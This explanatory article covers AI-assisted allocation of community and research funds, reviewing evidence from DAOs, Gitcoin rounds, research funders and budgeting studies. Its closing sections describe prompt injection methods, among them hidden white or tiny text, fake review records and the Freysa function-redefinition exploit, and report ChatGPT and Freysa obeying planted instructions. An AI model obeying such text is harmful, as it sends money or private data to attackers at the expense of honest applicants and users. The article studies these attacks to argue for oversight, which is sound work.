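# Using AI systems to allocate a community's resources: manipulation risks and the case for human oversight

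## What does it mean to let an AI system allocate a community's money?

Many communities hold money in common. A city district may have a neighbourhood budget, a foundation may run a grant programme, and the users of a piece of open-source software may keep a shared treasury. Whoever or whatever decides which projects get a share is the allocator, and the people and projects that ask for money are the applicants. For most of history the allocator was a group of people or a voting rule. Some communities now pass part of the work to a language model, an AI system that reads and produces text, like the ones behind ChatGPT. The model may summarise applications, score them, or pick the winners. Most of the risk arises because the applicants write most of what the model reads and also profit from a high score.

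### Committees, votes and formulas

The most familiar way to allocate a community's money is by committee. A few people read the applications, argue about them and choose which to fund. They can call applicants with questions, and they often know the field, but they also get tired and know some applicants better than others. Participatory budgeting opens the decision to more people by letting residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a public budget. It began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989, and cities around the world have since adopted it.

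Members of a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, also vote on how to spend its money, which is held on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). Weiss (2026), in *Crypto’s most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, likens most DAOs to public companies, because a member's influence depends on how much of the organisation's cryptocurrency they own. Software counts the votes and can carry out the result without a treasurer. Members who do not want to follow every proposal can have a delegate vote for them.

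Voting and plain donations both have known weaknesses as ways to fund public goods, which benefit many people whether or not they paid. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) describe these problems in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*. One vote per person records how many people want a project but not how badly they want it, so a project of great value to a small group tends to lose. With donations, each donor stops giving once another dollar is no longer worth it to that donor alone. Because donors don't count the benefit to everyone else, the shortage of money is worse for projects that serve more people.

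Their remedy is quadratic funding, a rule that tops up donations from a matching pool. A project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ to cₙ are the individual donations and F is what the project receives. For example, suppose three projects each collect $100 from the public.

| Donations | Collected | Total under the formula | Top-up from the pool |
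|---|---|---|---|
| 1 donor gives $100 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| 4 donors give $25 each | $100 | $400 | $300 |
| 25 donors give $4 each | $100 | $2,500 | $2,400 |

A sponsor has to supply the $2,700 in top-ups. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) points out that with two or more donors, the formula always awards more than the public gave. A sponsor with only $900 can shrink every top-up to a third, which leaves the projects with $100, $200 and $900. Their ranking stays the same, but they receive less in total than the table shows.

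The square roots are there so that donors stop giving at the point where more spending would be a waste. In the project with four donors, a donor who puts in one more dollar raises the project's total by about four dollars, so that donor will keep giving as long as a dollar of project funding is worth at least 25 cents to him or her personally. When all four donors stop, the last dollar is worth 25 cents to each of them, or one dollar to the group. The same reasoning works for any number of donors and any mix of amounts, but Buterin and colleagues assume that donors act independently and that the organiser can tell real people apart. One donor of $100 who poses as twenty-five people moves from the top row of the table to the bottom.

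### Too many decisions for the attention members have

Whichever method a community picks, it needs people to read proposals and form a view, and most don't. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, reports that participation in DAOs averages 6.3% and that the top tenth of voters hold 76.2% of the voting power. In Compound and Uniswap, two well-known financial DAOs, as few as three to five voters can decide most votes. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) compares the same 6.3% with participation of 70 to 80% in traditional corporations.

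More recent numbers look no better. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) examined 54 DAOs and found that in the median one, the number of addresses voting on recent proposals was about 3.2% of the number of registered delegates. The largest delegate held a median of 42% of all delegated votes, and the ten largest together held about 98%. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where the comparison was possible, the largest delegate alone could meet the quorum, the minimum turnout that makes a vote valid. Meeting the quorum does not by itself pass a proposal, and the data don't show that large delegates collude, but a few people may in practice control an organisation that appears to be run by many.

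Low turnout is common in DAOs but not inevitable, and the figures depend heavily on what is counted. *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* (2025) reports a median share of active members of 4.16%, with smaller DAOs doing better than large ones. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) reports average participation of about 64% in the DAOs of the Internet Computer blockchain. That figure is a share of voting power rather than of people, so a few large holders who always vote can push it high.

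The best evidence that a lack of attention keeps voters away comes from *Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance* (Tchuente, 2026), which followed 136 DAOs between 2020 and 2022. Up to about nine proposals a quarter, ten per cent more proposals went with roughly eleven per cent more voters. Beyond that point, the same increase went with only about six per cent more. Tchuente warns that busy quarters may also be quarters of disputes or treasury trouble, so the pattern does not prove that workload keeps people away. The concentration of votes may be another explanation. If ten delegates hold 98% of the votes, a small holder who skips the reading is behaving sensibly, and a machine that does the reading will not make that holder's vote count for more.

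Even so, the attention problem is the main reason communities give for wanting AI. Kevin Owocki, a co-founder of the grant platform Gitcoin, advocates its use in *AI Agents and Public Goods* (Owocki, 2026). Owocki describes the funding of public goods as fundamentally an information problem about who deserves money, who contributed what, and how much good it did. For example, the web of software projects around the blockchain Ethereum has more than 40,000 links between projects and the tools they depend on, too many for a committee to weigh one by one. Owocki favours having members vote on strategy, values and limits on risk, while AI agents handle individual decisions within those limits. But Owocki concedes that applicants will learn to write for the machine, and that nobody has worked out who answers for a bad award.

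Disappointment with mass voting has made such ideas easier to promote. According to Weiss, Ali Yahya, a partner in the crypto arm of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in June 2026 that the industry had learned "the hard way that direct democracy is a bad idea" from ten years of DAOs. Yahya still expects new founders to reinvent DAOs. Weiss is sceptical, arguing that people are messy and technology does not change that.

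### What the model does with an application

Someone at the fund writes instructions that state the fund's purpose, the criteria, and the scoring scale. A program combines these instructions with the text of one application and sends both to the language model. The model then generates a score and a few sentences of reasons, piece by piece, from patterns it learned in training. The program extracts the score and moves on to the next application. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the applicant has built what the application describes, unless the fund also gives the model tools for looking things up. Because the model receives both the fund's instructions and the applicant's prose as text, it can confuse the two. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an applicant plants text that the AI treats as an instruction.

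In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) built a more elaborate version for DAOs and tested it in simulation on 3,383 past proposals from eight of them. Software tools fetched the proposal and its voting record, the tone of the forum discussion, how the vote was moving over time, and changes in the token's price in the days around the vote. They prompted the model to select the option that would do most for the organisation's long-term growth and to justify its choice. They chose growth as the goal, but a community that cares more about fairness between projects, or about keeping old software running, would have to write a different prompt and might get different winners. The model also saw which way the real vote was leaning, so its strong agreement with the human outcomes is weaker evidence about its judgement than it would be if the model had worked from the proposal alone.

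A community can use an AI system in four ways. The system can advise reviewers by giving them a summary and a list of doubts, while they still read the applications and make their own choices. It can score applications, and people or a fixed rule then use the scores to decide. It can make the binding decision itself, so that money moves without anyone's approval. Or it can vote on behalf of a member, casting one vote among many. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) gives the example of the UOMI Network, where AI agents cast token holders' votes according to preset rules.

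The harm a mistake can do depends on which of these positions the AI holds. If it writes a misleading summary, a reviewer who opens the application can still catch the problem. If it votes on a member's behalf, it controls only that member's votes, which matter very little for a small holder and a great deal for a delegate with 42% of the total. But if thousands of members rely on the same model, the same error may affect all their votes. People are most likely to misjudge how much power they have handed over when the AI scores applications. If a fund automatically pays the top scorers, the AI is making the binding decision, even if the fund's website describes its role differently.

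Much of this is still at the design stage in DAOs. Xia and colleagues reviewed five AI governance systems from 2024 and 2025, including DAO-AI, and found that none had run in a working DAO with real stakes. They also warn that AI could worsen the concentration of power it is supposed to reduce if many members delegate to one capable agent.

### Buterin's warning

On 10 September 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT support for tools that connect it to other software, including a user's email and calendar. Two days later Eito Miyamura, the founder of a company called EdisonWatch, published a demonstration of an attack that used these connections. An attacker who knows only the victim's email address sends a calendar invitation containing instructions for ChatGPT. When the victim asks ChatGPT to check the calendar, it reads the invitation, even if the victim hasn't accepted it. ChatGPT then follows the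 instructions, searches the victim's email and sends what it finds to the attacker. The feature required users to confirm actions by hand, but Miyamura said that people tire of such requests and click "confirm" without looking.

On 13 September, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum and one of the three people who proposed quadratic funding, warned that if an AI allocates funding, "people WILL put a jailbreak plus 'gimme all the money'" wherever they can. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* reproduces the post. A jailbreak is text that gets a model to abandon its rules. A grant application, like a calendar invitation, is written by a stranger and read by a model on somebody else's behalf, but the grant applicant stands to receive money. Buterin proposed an open market of competing AI models, overseen by a human jury.

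Sreeram Kannan, the founder of the blockchain project EigenLayer, replied that jailbreaks were a short-term problem that developers would solve fairly quickly. Another user argued that smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, could set in advance what the AI may do with the money. Smart contracts could help, since they can cap the payment to any one applicant, but they can't determine whether the applicant deserved it.

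### A fund with fifty applications

Suppose a community fund has $100,000 and receives fifty written applications. A language model scores them, and the ten applicants with the highest scores receive $10,000 each. No one reviews the result before the money goes out.

Using a model saves the members time. If three reviewers each spent twenty minutes on every application, 50 applications would take fifty hours to review, which is tedious but possible. Reviewing 5,000 applications would take 5,000 hours, which few volunteer committees could manage. An applicant with a good project and no friends on the committee may also benefit, provided the model judges the project and not how polished the English is.

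The fund writes perhaps a page of instructions for the AI system, and the applicants write the rest of its input. Without manipulation, an applicant with average prospects has a one-in-five chance of a grant, which is worth $2,000. An applicant who can guarantee a place in the top ten raises that to $10,000. The reward for manipulation is the $8,000 difference, and adding a sentence to a document takes almost no effort.

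The fixed size of the grants makes Buterin's scenario less severe, because no single application can collect more than a tenth of the money. But ten applications that use the same trick can collect all of it.

Each successful manipulation takes a grant from the applicant who would have come tenth. That applicant drops to eleventh place, receives the same rejection as thirty-nine others and has no particular reason to suspect manipulation. The members also lose whatever the displaced project would have done for them beyond what the manipulator's project does. Their accounts will not show this loss, because the ten highest-scoring applicants each received $10,000, as the rules require.

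## Where have AI systems already helped to allocate funds, and how well did they choose?

Few real funds have paid out on an AI's scores alone, as the imaginary fund with fifty applications did. Most have had people review the AI's scores before paying, though some reviewers read every application and others check only the rejections. The record is short, and the funders themselves wrote much of it.

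### Fifty projects and two models

Regen Coordination (2025), a partnership of three groups that back environmental and community projects with blockchain tools, ran one of the best-documented rounds in spring 2025. It was part of Gitcoin's 23rd grants round. Fifty projects competed for a matching pool of $96,000, and 579 donors gave $10,817 of their own.

The organisers collected each project's application and its activity reports from Karma GAP, a site where projects log what they have done. They gave this material to two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, in separate sessions so that neither could influence the other. Each model wrote a report and scored the project from 1 to 10 on five criteria:

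- awareness and adoption of crypto tools for environmental work
- activity on the Celo and Ethereum blockchains
- direct local benefit, whether ecological, social or economic
- results compared with the project's resources and past funding
- active goals and plans

A council drawn from the partner groups then reviewed the reports. Every project received at least three human reviews, and the average of the reviewers' scores became its final rating, so people could overrule the models on any project. But the reviewers started from the models' reports, so their scores are not an independent check on the AI.

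The organisers distributed $90,000 in matching money. They allocated half of it, about $45,000, according to this rating, using scores that AI had drafted and people had revised. They allocated the other half according to donations, using Gitcoin's usual version of quadratic funding, which takes account of clusters among donors.

The money was spread fairly evenly. The top project received less than $4,000 in matching and most projects received more than $1,000. The organisers liked the even spread but conceded that it may have under-rewarded the best projects. Rating projects on a scale of 1 to 10 makes this likely. If the $45,000 is divided in proportion to the ratings and the average rating is 6, a project rated 9 gets $1,350 and a project rated 3 gets $450. This threefold difference is far smaller than the 25-fold gap that quadratic funding can produce.

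The choice of criteria also mattered. A parallel round for the Mediterranean, with 12 projects and $10,000, used the same five. Many applicants were local groups new to crypto, and they scored poorly on the first two criteria, so any crypto activity a group had weighed heavily in its final score. The models may have applied the criteria correctly, but the criteria suited a different set of applicants, and the Mediterranean organisers concluded that they needed their own.

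The nine people who filled in the main round's feedback form gave the round an average of 4.65 out of 5. The fairness of the outcome got the lowest mark, 4.3. Nine responses are too few to show how unsuccessful applicants felt. Across the main round and its regional partners, one respondent complained that the evaluation favoured people who were good at describing their work in technical, metrics-heavy language, and others worried that council members had projects in their own rounds. The AI did not save the organisers much work, because they gathered data by hand, rewrote their prompts repeatedly, and ran each project through the models one at a time.

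In this round, several projects with few donors but high ratings gained money, and a few popular projects with low ratings lost some. This shows that the ratings affected the allocation, but not that they improved it. To find out, somebody would have to check later what the projects had achieved. The Token Engineering Commons, another group in the Gitcoin network, had an easier task because it judged finished work, which takes less guesswork than judging a plan. According to Gitcoin's *GG23 Token Engineering the Superchain Part 2*, it returned to 18 projects from an earlier round, used AI to help assess which milestones they had reached, and rewarded nine.

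### Politicians with written values

The remaining $6,000 of the Regen pool went to an experiment by DeepGov, an offshoot of deep funding (a design that pairs competing AI models with a human jury). DeepGov builds what it calls AI politicians, which are language models that each follow a written constitution. The team surveyed Gitcoin's community about its values and used the answers to create three characters with different priorities: Grant, the "Gitcoin Communist" (fairness and collective benefit); Luna, the "Open Source Capitalist" (efficiency and measurable results); and Panda, the "Regenerator" (the environment and spreading money across regions).

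All three read every application in the open-source part of Gitcoin's 23rd round, and each published its reviews and a proposed division of the money. The community was to elect one of them to manage a separate $25,000 pool that Owocki had put up. DeepGov gave each voter 100 credits, plus five for every dollar they had previously donated on Gitcoin. Voting was quadratic, so the number of votes a person could cast for a candidate was the square root of the credits they spent on that candidate. A voter who had never donated could cast up to 10 votes for Luna, while one who had donated $1,000 could cast about 71.

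Voters control this system by choosing between politicians, and therefore between sets of values, but they do not correct individual grants. If Grant and Luna disagree about a project, checking the facts may not settle which of them is right, because they have different goals for the money. Anyone measuring the system's accuracy would have to specify whose values they were using as the standard.

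Regen Coordination used the AI politicians to divide its $6,000 as a bonus on top of the main matching, and announced the allocations after the round. Split evenly among all fifty projects, the bonus would have been $120 each, so a poor decision could not have done much harm. A proposed successor, *DeepGov DebateArena*, would let anyone create an AI politician that shares their values.

### Research funders and the first cut

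Research funders allocate far larger sums and have a more pressing reason to want help. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, allocates more than £8 billion a year. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI to smooth peer review* reports that applications to UKRI rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants it funds halved. An applicant's chance of success has therefore fallen by nearly three quarters, and reviewers spend much more of their time on proposals that will fail.

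The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona, which distributes €145 million a year for research, uses AI to prescreen applications. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), several of whom work for the foundation or its technical partners, described the pilot in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*. Three algorithms, trained on past applications, look for proposals with little chance of success. Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* gives figures for one round. The algorithms flagged 122 of 714 applications, and two human reviewers reinstated 46 of these and rejected 76. Specialists reviewed the remaining 638, including the reinstated 46, and 34 received funding.

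The human reviewers thus overturned 38% of the AI's rejections. This probably overstates the AI's error rate, because a proposal only had to look worth a proper review to be reinstated. Only 34 proposals received awards in total, so at least 12 of the 46 reinstated proposals failed later, and probably nearly all of them did.

A more serious error would be to reject a proposal that would have won. Nobody knows how many of the 76 rejected proposals would have won, because the specialists never read them. If the foundation had discarded 76 of the 714 at random, it would have lost between three and four of its 34 winners on average. The algorithms and the two reviewers presumably did better than that, but the foundation would have to send some rejected proposals to specialists to learn how much better. The screening left the specialists with about 11% fewer proposals to read. Science|Business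 reports that the foundation's own evaluators were sceptical, and notes the objection that a language model cannot explain why it turned a proposal down. A system trained on past applications may also mark down an unusual idea because it does not resemble earlier winners.

Technopolis Group, a consultancy, cites evidence from a national programme in India that automated screening can exclude promising proposals before any expert reads them. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses machine learning to match proposals with reviewers and to analyse the reviewers' reports, but keeps it out of judgements of merit.

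In July 2026, UKRI promised to cut grant processing times by at least half by 2031, partly through automation, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026). UKRI's *Improving the funding service* outlines its first trial of AI-assisted assessment, which compares an AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. UKRI has also paid for a simulation of AI-assisted review panels that uses data on both funded and unfunded applications. The researchers running the simulation intend to keep people in charge, according to KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*.

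The Innovation and Research Caucus' *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025) recommends that funders use AI to pre-screen and classify applications but not for peer review or final decisions. This distinction is hard to maintain, because a rejection at pre-screening is final unless somebody reinstates the application. The University of Sheffield's project page *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?* lists a *Science* article about researchers' dismay at a British funder's use of "AI triage" to reject proposals.

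### A tournament and an audit

Stanford Impact Labs, a Stanford University funder of research on social problems, tested whether AI could shortlist proposals. Its *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes the method. The lab receives over 70 short proposals a year, and generalist reviewers normally choose about 15 for experts to study more closely. In the trial, several AI agents first analysed each proposal and reviewed the related research. Another agent then compared proposals two at a time, in more than a thousand matches, and explained which was stronger. Seventy proposals can form 2,415 pairs, so a thousand matches cover fewer than half of them. The lab used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, to turn the results into a full ranking.

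In the standard form of Elo, a proposal A with rating R_A has this expected score against a proposal B with rating R_B:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much one match can change a rating. With K at 32, beating an equal opponent adds 16 points, and beating an opponent rated 400 points higher adds about 29. A proposal therefore rises faster by beating strong rivals, and two proposals that never met can be compared by their ratings.

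The AI ranked the whole pool in two days for about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process. The lab also tested the system on more than 200 applications from the previous four years. The system was about as good as the generalist reviewers at identifying the proposals the lab eventually funded, although it would have shortlisted somewhat different ones.

This comparison gave the human generalists an advantage, because experts could fund only proposals that the generalists had let through, so the generalists could not have rejected a winner. The AI had no such advantage and still did as well. But tests on old applications can also make an AI look better than it is. Agents that search the literature might find papers that a winning project published later, unless the lab hid them. And if the AI preferred some proposals that the lab rejected, nobody knows how those would have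 turned out.

In the current funding cycle, the lab showed AI reports to its decision-makers before they finished the shortlist. The reports raised points that the reviewers had missed about borderline proposals, and later helped the lab find suitable experts. Applicants could opt out, and people at the lab still review every proposal. The lab suspects the AI may favour certain fields or methods, and has not yet worked out whether this would be bias or better judgement.

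*Did AI Get It Right?* reports an audit by MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures. People reviewed 80 entries that an AI had passed or failed and agreed with it on 70. Eight of the ten disagreements were entries that the AI had passed and people would have failed, which wastes reviewers' time but doesn't deny any applicant a chance. The other two were entries that the AI had failed and people had passed. On a second look, MIT Solve decided that the people had been wrong about one of them, which left one clear case of an unfair rejection. With only 80 entries, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 93%.

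In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to an AI assistant called Diella and said that it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and free them of corruption. The title isn't evidence that Diella chooses well, but an audit like MIT Solve's could begin to show whether it does.

### Why 92.5% agreement proves little

These funders nearly always compare the AI with past human decisions. DAO-AI, the simulated voter from Capponi and colleagues, shows how misleading that comparison can be. It matched the real outcome in 92.5% of 3,382 past votes, while the average human voter, by their count, matched it in 76.6%.

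Most of that gap comes from how they counted. To get 76.6%, they took everyone who had voted at least five times, worked out how often each person was on the winning side, and averaged over people. Someone who turned up for only a few bitter disputes counts as much as someone who voted on hundreds of routine proposals. The AI voted on everything. The gap looks quite different when they sort the votes by type:

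| Type of vote | Proposals | People agreed with outcome | AI agreed with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, proposal asks for a change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Two options, no change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
| Several options, proposal asks for a change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Several options, no change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

If one weights each row by its number of proposals, the AI still scores 92.5%, but people score 88.1%. The AI's advantage shrinks from 16 points to 4.4.

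Capponi and colleagues also report a mean alignment of 0.912 for the AI and 0.908 for people. The AI's figure is the share of voting power that chose the same option as the AI, averaged over all proposals. The human figure may be a mistake, because their tables also give 0.908 as the AI's own agreement with voters when each voter counts once, however many tokens they hold. The median they report for people, 0.96, also matches the AI's figure on that measure. If they mislabelled these numbers, the comparison does not involve human performance.

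But we would learn little even from a correct comparison, because most of these votes were not close. The winning option had 94% of the voting power on average, and 99% in the median vote. If a DAO passes 95 of every 100 proposals, a program that always votes yes will match the outcome 95 times. It will also vote for all five proposals that the members rejected, which may include one that would have emptied the treasury.

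A fairer test uses the 156 contested votes, in which the winning option had no more than 60% of the voting power. The AI matched the outcome in 54.2% of them. Among the 118 with two main options, it matched 58.1%, which is hard to distinguish statistically from chance with so few votes. In contested votes, the AI sided with about two thirds of the individual voters but less than half of the voting power, so some of its "errors" may be cases where a few large holders outvoted everyone else. Whether those choices were wrong depends on whether the DAO should give each member an equal say or weight votes by tokens held.

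In the main test, the AI could see the votes already cast, so it might have copied them. Capponi and colleagues also ran a version in which the model had only the proposal, the proposer's reputation and similar past cases. Agreement fell only from 92.45% to 91.68%, and 134 choices changed, so copying the running tally explains very little of the result. Some of these public votes may still have been in the training data, and the model could do well by learning that DAOs usually approve proposals.

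They also looked for evidence that the AI's choices were good for the organisations. Depending on the type of vote, the price of the DAO's token rose after 32% to 52% of the decisions that the AI supported, and after 46% to 48% of those that the DAOs adopted. Since the AI and the DAOs mostly chose the same thing, we would expect similar numbers whether or not the choices were wise. The price changes were also measured over only a few days around each vote, although the model's instructions were to aim for long-term growth.

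Gitcoin's *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* describes a contest in which data scientists competed to forecast how the 23rd funding round would divide its money. Predicting the division is a different skill from choosing a good one, because a perfect forecast would have reproduced any mistakes the round made.

### Dividing a budget

Participatory budgeting allows a cleaner test, because anyone can judge a list of projects against residents' votes and check whether it fits the budget. Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, gave 24 budgeting problems to three openly available language models from 2024. Each problem had 10 or 20 projects, about 75 voters recruited online, and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000. The models had to choose the projects that would most satisfy voters without overspending.

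For comparison, Damle and Faltings used a simple program that ranks projects by votes divided by cost and funds them in that order, skipping any that no longer fit the budget. On average, the models' choices gave voters 67% of the benefit that the program's choices did. Depending on how the voters' wishes were presented, 20% to 28% of the models' answers were unusable because they exceeded the budget or broke the required format.

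One model chose five projects that cost over $800,000 against a budget of $500,000. Its response pointed out the overspend and included a plan to keep only three projects, but its final answer listed all five. On another problem, it stopped after spending $137,000, while the program had spent $481,400. The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 reached 59% of the program's benefit when the prompt told it to follow the program's steps, and 90% when the prompt described the task as fitting the most valuable items into a limited space.

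Damle and Faltings also tested the models without the votes, giving them only the voters' age, sex and education. The models achieved 68% of the benchmark, the same as with the votes. Damle and Faltings take this as a sign that language models can infer what a community wants, but it could equally mean that the models made poor use of the votes. Even if Damle and Faltings are right, a community should be wary of relying on such inferences, since residents might reasonably object to a budget based on what people of their age and education tend to like.

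The models reached 70% when votes were written out as sentences. That suggests using a model to turn residents' comments into preferences and an ordinary program to allocate the money. Newer models would make fewer arithmetic mistakes, but a few lines of code can do the calculation instantly, so a fund has little reason to ask any language model to do it.

*Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (Thach, Sha and Chan, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to write rules for choosing projects, as short computer programs, rather than to choose the projects itself. A search procedure tested these rules on real budgets, kept the best, had the model combine or modify them, and repeated the cycle. Each rule earned points for the benefit it gave voters, as a share of the maximum possible, and lost a full point on any budget where its fairness fell below a threshold.

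Fairness here means that a group of like-minded voters gets its share. If a fifth of the voters all want a playground that costs a fifth of the budget, they should end up with at least as much as the playground would have given them. One of the rules that the AI wrote gives each project this priority:

priority = √a / (1 + c/b)

Here a is the share of voters who approve of the project, c is its cost and b is the whole budget. The city funds projects in order of priority until the money runs out. The square root keeps popular projects from dominating, because four times the approval only doubles the priority. The denominator mildly favours cheaper projects, since even a project that costs the entire budget only has its priority cut in half.

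Thach and colleagues worked with 617 real budgets from the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands. The following results come from 225 budgets with at least 1,000 voters each. A voter's benefit here is the amount of money that goes to projects they approved. Both measures in the results run from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Benefit to voters | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible total benefit | 1.00 | 0.54 |
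| Most approved projects first | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Method of Equal Shares, with leftover money spent | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Rules written by the AI | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The Method of Equal Shares, which people designed, is among the best-known fair rules. Compared with it, the AI's rules gave slightly more benefit but slightly less fairness on these large budgets, and did slightly better on both measures on 133 smaller budgets. Being able to see such a rule before anybody votes may matter more to a community than these small differences. Residents can argue about the formula, reject it, or recalculate the result themselves, none of which is possible when a language model produces a new score for each application.

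### Easy rejections and close calls

When applications are honest, AI systems seem to be most reliable at identifying the weak ones. MIT Solve's AI marked some entries as needing human review, and only 3% of those reached the semi-finals, so it seems to have been good at noticing weak entries. But Technopolis Group points out that the decisions that matter most in a competition are often about applications in the middle. In the fund with fifty applications, swapping the tenth and eleventh sends $10,000 to a different applicant, while ranking a hopeless project 45th instead of 50th changes nothing. DAO-AI did little better than chance on close votes, and Stanford Impact Labs now wants to use AI to give its reviewers more time for close decisions.

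Human decisions are an unreliable standard for judging AI here too. Petr Knoth, a researcher on the UKRI-funded simulation, notes that tired reviewers often produce results that resemble a lottery. If chance decided part of a past round, even an excellent allocator would disagree with some of the results, and a model that agreed with all of them would have reproduced the chance decisions as well as the considered ones. On present evidence, AI can do a first screening about as well as hurried generalists, for a fraction of the cost. Nobody has yet shown that it chooses better projects, because funders rarely learn what the rejected ones would have achieved.

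These accuracy figures also depend on who the applicants were writing for. DAO-AI used 3,382 proposals written to persuade human voters, and most applicants in Stanford's four years of old files had no reason to expect an AI reader. Once a fund announces that a model will score applications, applicants will start writing for the model.

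## How can an applicant plant instructions that the AI obeys?

An applicant who expects a language model to score the application can add a sentence telling the model to give it full marks. This attack, which Buterin warned about, is called prompt injection. Most attempts fail against the best current models when extra safeguards are switched on. A fund that awards grants based on the model's scores still has reason to worry, because trying the attack takes almost no effort and an applicant could win a grant if it works.

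### How an applicant's words become orders

The model receives the fund's instructions and the applicant's text as one sequence, and any word of either can influence the score, no matter who wrote it.

Developers put markers around the different parts of the input and train models to give the operator's part more weight. But the markers are in the same sequence as the rest of the text, and the extra weight is a learned tendency that the software doesn't enforce. A language model has no separate field for text that must never be run as a command. A bank's payment program has such a field for the customer's name, so a customer who types a command there achieves nothing.

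A human reviewer who finds a demand for full marks in an application knows that the applicant wrote it to get a higher score. Models usually infer this from the context too, so attackers try to make the context misleading. Some simply demand full marks. Others write that the earlier instructions no longer apply, or imitate the record of a finished review so that the model continues as if the decision had already been made. Many attackers combine these methods.

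If nobody reads the applications, as in the fund with fifty applications, an applicant can leave the planted text in plain view. If people might look, the applicant can hide it in white letters on a white page, one-point type, words beyond the edge of the page, or a PDF layer that the screen does not show. A program that extracts text from the file usually includes the hidden text but drops its colour and size, so the model receives it as ordinary text. Pictures can carry an attack as well. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), an overview of AI in scientific peer review, cites a benchmark in which changes to a paper's figures alone shifted the scores that AI reviewers gave.

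The fund may let the model check an applicant's claims by opening the project's website, code or forum threads. This makes it harder to invent achievements, but it also gives the applicant more places to plant text. A website's owner can add a sentence the day before the review and delete it the day after. Anyone can post in an open forum, so a rival could plant an instruction to mark the project down.

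### The agent that was told never to pay

In November 2024, developers put an AI agent called Freysa in charge of a pot of cryptocurrency and instructed it never to give the money away. Anyone could pay a fee to send it a message and try to get the money out. The fee started at about $10 and rose with each message, and most of it went into the pot. The first 481 messages failed, but the 482nd won about $47,000.

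The winner needed only a message, which posed as the start of a new session that outranked the developers' instructions. In it, the winner redefined the function that released the money as the one to use when money came in, then offered a small donation to the pot. Freysa accepted the donation by calling the function, which paid out everything.

The developers' rule was still in the model's text at that moment, but under the winner's definitions, calling the function did not break it. A rule written in ordinary code, such as a $100 limit on any payment, would have protected most of the pot whatever the model wrote.

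One success in 482 attempts is a rate of about 0.2%, which would look excellent in a safety test. But Freysa's players had to pay for every attempt, and a message cost hundreds of dollars by the end, while most grant applicants pay nothing.

### What people already hide in documents

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how often people attempt such attacks without an invitation like Freysa's. They searched 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment platform, for text that software could extract but a person would not see. Their detector first applied simple rules, such as flagging type smaller than four points or letters almost the same colour as the page. A language model then judged whether each flagged passage was an attempt at manipulation or an accident of formatting. The detector identified attempts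 in 2,030 résumés, about 1% of the total.

More than 90% of the résumés with hidden text contained no instructions, only material such as lists of skills, invented experience and requirements copied from the job advertisement. About 140 résumés, or roughly seven in every 10,000, contained an instruction to the AI, based on the shares that Zhang and colleagues report for their two sets of résumés. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a press account of the research, describes all the hidden text, found in 1% of résumés, as instructions, which overstates the number of résumés with instructions more than tenfold.

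Applicants hid keywords in their résumés before AI screening existed. They were already doing so in 2019, presumably to get past keyword searches. Hidden keywords may also work better than hidden instructions on today's systems, because many of these systems sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education before scoring it. They file an invented skill under skills but have no field for an instruction to hire the applicant.

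The share of résumés with hidden text has fallen since 2024, although Duke University also says that the practice is accelerating quickly. In the older of two sets of résumés, the share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the newer set, which starts in July 2024, it fell from about 1.5% to about 1.0%. The estimated number of such résumés each month still grew, because more people were applying. Instructions made up 9.5% of the cases in the newer set and 4.3% in the older one, so they may be becoming more common.

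The 1% figure is rough. Zhang and colleagues checked samples by hand and estimated that 86% of the detector's flags were correct. They also read 100 résumés that the detector had passed and found no hidden text, but with a sample that small, the detector could still have missed hidden text in up to 3% of résumés, three times the rate they measured. They did not test whether hidden text helped anyone get a job.

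In July 2026 Matthew Elliott, who was suing a company in Connecticut without a lawyer, tried the same trick in court. He filed two documents containing instructions in tiny white text for any AI reading them to agree with the filing. Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* reports that the judge, Walter Spader, noticed odd stretches of white space while reading the case on paper. The court warned Elliott on 31 July. He kept hiding messages, including a link to a SpongeBob video, and on 6 August Spader withdrew his right to file electronically. Elliott must now bring every document to the clerk's office on paper, which makes hidden white text harmless.

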